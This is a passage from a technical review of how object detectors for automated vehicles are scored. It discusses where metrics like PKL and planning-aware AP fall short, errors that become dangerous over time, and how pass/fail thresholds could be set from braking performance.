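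Liao and colleagues (2026) repeat these correlations and use them to estimate how many accidents better detection could prevent. They assume 5.48 collisions a year at a junction with some automated traffic, and estimate that sharing sensor data between vehicles and roadside equipment would reduce this to 2.67. To get this estimate, they combine a correlation of 0.8 with the random variation in yearly accident numbers. That variation is mostly luck and would exist even if every vehicle had the same detector, so it can't show how many collisions a better detector would prevent. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions.

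Results are less encouraging for systems that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that, in CARLA, two existing scores had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, while its new score reached 0.69. The three scores are based on predicted driving actions, not boxes, so these figures don't apply directly to detectors.

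A more important limitation for scenario-based testing is that both detector studies compare averages for whole detectors, while a tester needs to know whether a low score in a particular scene means the vehicle would crash there. A score can rank 16 detectors well and still be wrong about most individual scenes, because errors in single scenes average out. Testers can check this by running a random sample of scenes in a closed loop, including some with good scores, and counting how many of the scenes with good scores end in a collision.

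### Errors that become dangerous later

Scores calculated from recordings are less reliable for errors whose consequences take time to develop. The 16 s miss in the Argoverse 2 recording is the clearest example. MDR used the recorded speeds, and the vehicle slowed down in time because its driving didn't depend on the detector being tested. MDR therefore measured the danger to a vehicle that had reacted to the missed car.

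A simple correction is to assume that the ego vehicle keeps the speed it had when the miss began. If it was driving at 8 m/s and the car ahead had stopped 30 m away, it would reach the car in less than 4 s, so a miss lasting 16 s would clearly be critical. This is a very simple form of closed-loop simulation. It exaggerates the danger if another sensor or a tracker would have detected the car, so it works best for deciding which errors to simulate properly.

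PKL is limited instead by the range of its planner, which covers an area that ends 60 m ahead. A vehicle travelling at 108 km/h needs 105 m to stop (Section 5), so it should already be braking for a stationary car 80 m ahead, but missing that car has no effect on PKL. By the time the car enters the planner's area, the vehicle can't stop before reaching it.

The occlusion filter in planning-aware AP has a similar effect. Suppose a detector picks up a cyclist, who then rides behind a parked van. If the tracker loses the cyclist, the vehicle may not slow down before the cyclist comes out. The filter removes the cyclist while the van is in the way, so the loss doesn't affect the score until the cyclist is visible again. Testers who score the tracker's output rather than single frames can avoid this by keeping a hidden object on the list of required objects for a few seconds after it was last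 visible.

### Who sets the limit

Passing or failing a scene by its danger score requires a limit, and the limits in use differ. A score of 0.5 is "good" on the scale Volk and colleagues published and "bad" on the *EPSM* scale, although the descriptions of both ratings include a low probability of minor injuries.

ISO 21448, the main safety standard, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's sensors or software aren't good enough for a situation, even though nothing is broken. It doesn't set a minimum recall, IoU or safety score. Manufacturers have to define how much remaining risk is acceptable and provide evidence that the vehicle meets their criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also appears to leave numerical targets for detectors to the manufacturer. *USC* describes the lack of a clear passing score as an open problem and notes that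 the EU's AI Act requires only "an appropriate level of performance".

Required deceleration is the easiest of these scores to turn into a limit, because testers can compare it with what the brakes can do. Suppose a vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road and reacts in 0.3 s. At 15 m/s, it needs 23 m to stop, so a detector has failed if it first finds a stationary car any closer than that. For phantoms, a tester could use the limit from the US braking standard in Section 7, about 2.5 m/s² of unnecessary deceleration. Both limits still depend on the motion model, but engineers can measure the vehicle's reaction time and braking performance, unlike a multiplier of 16 or a factor of 0.75.
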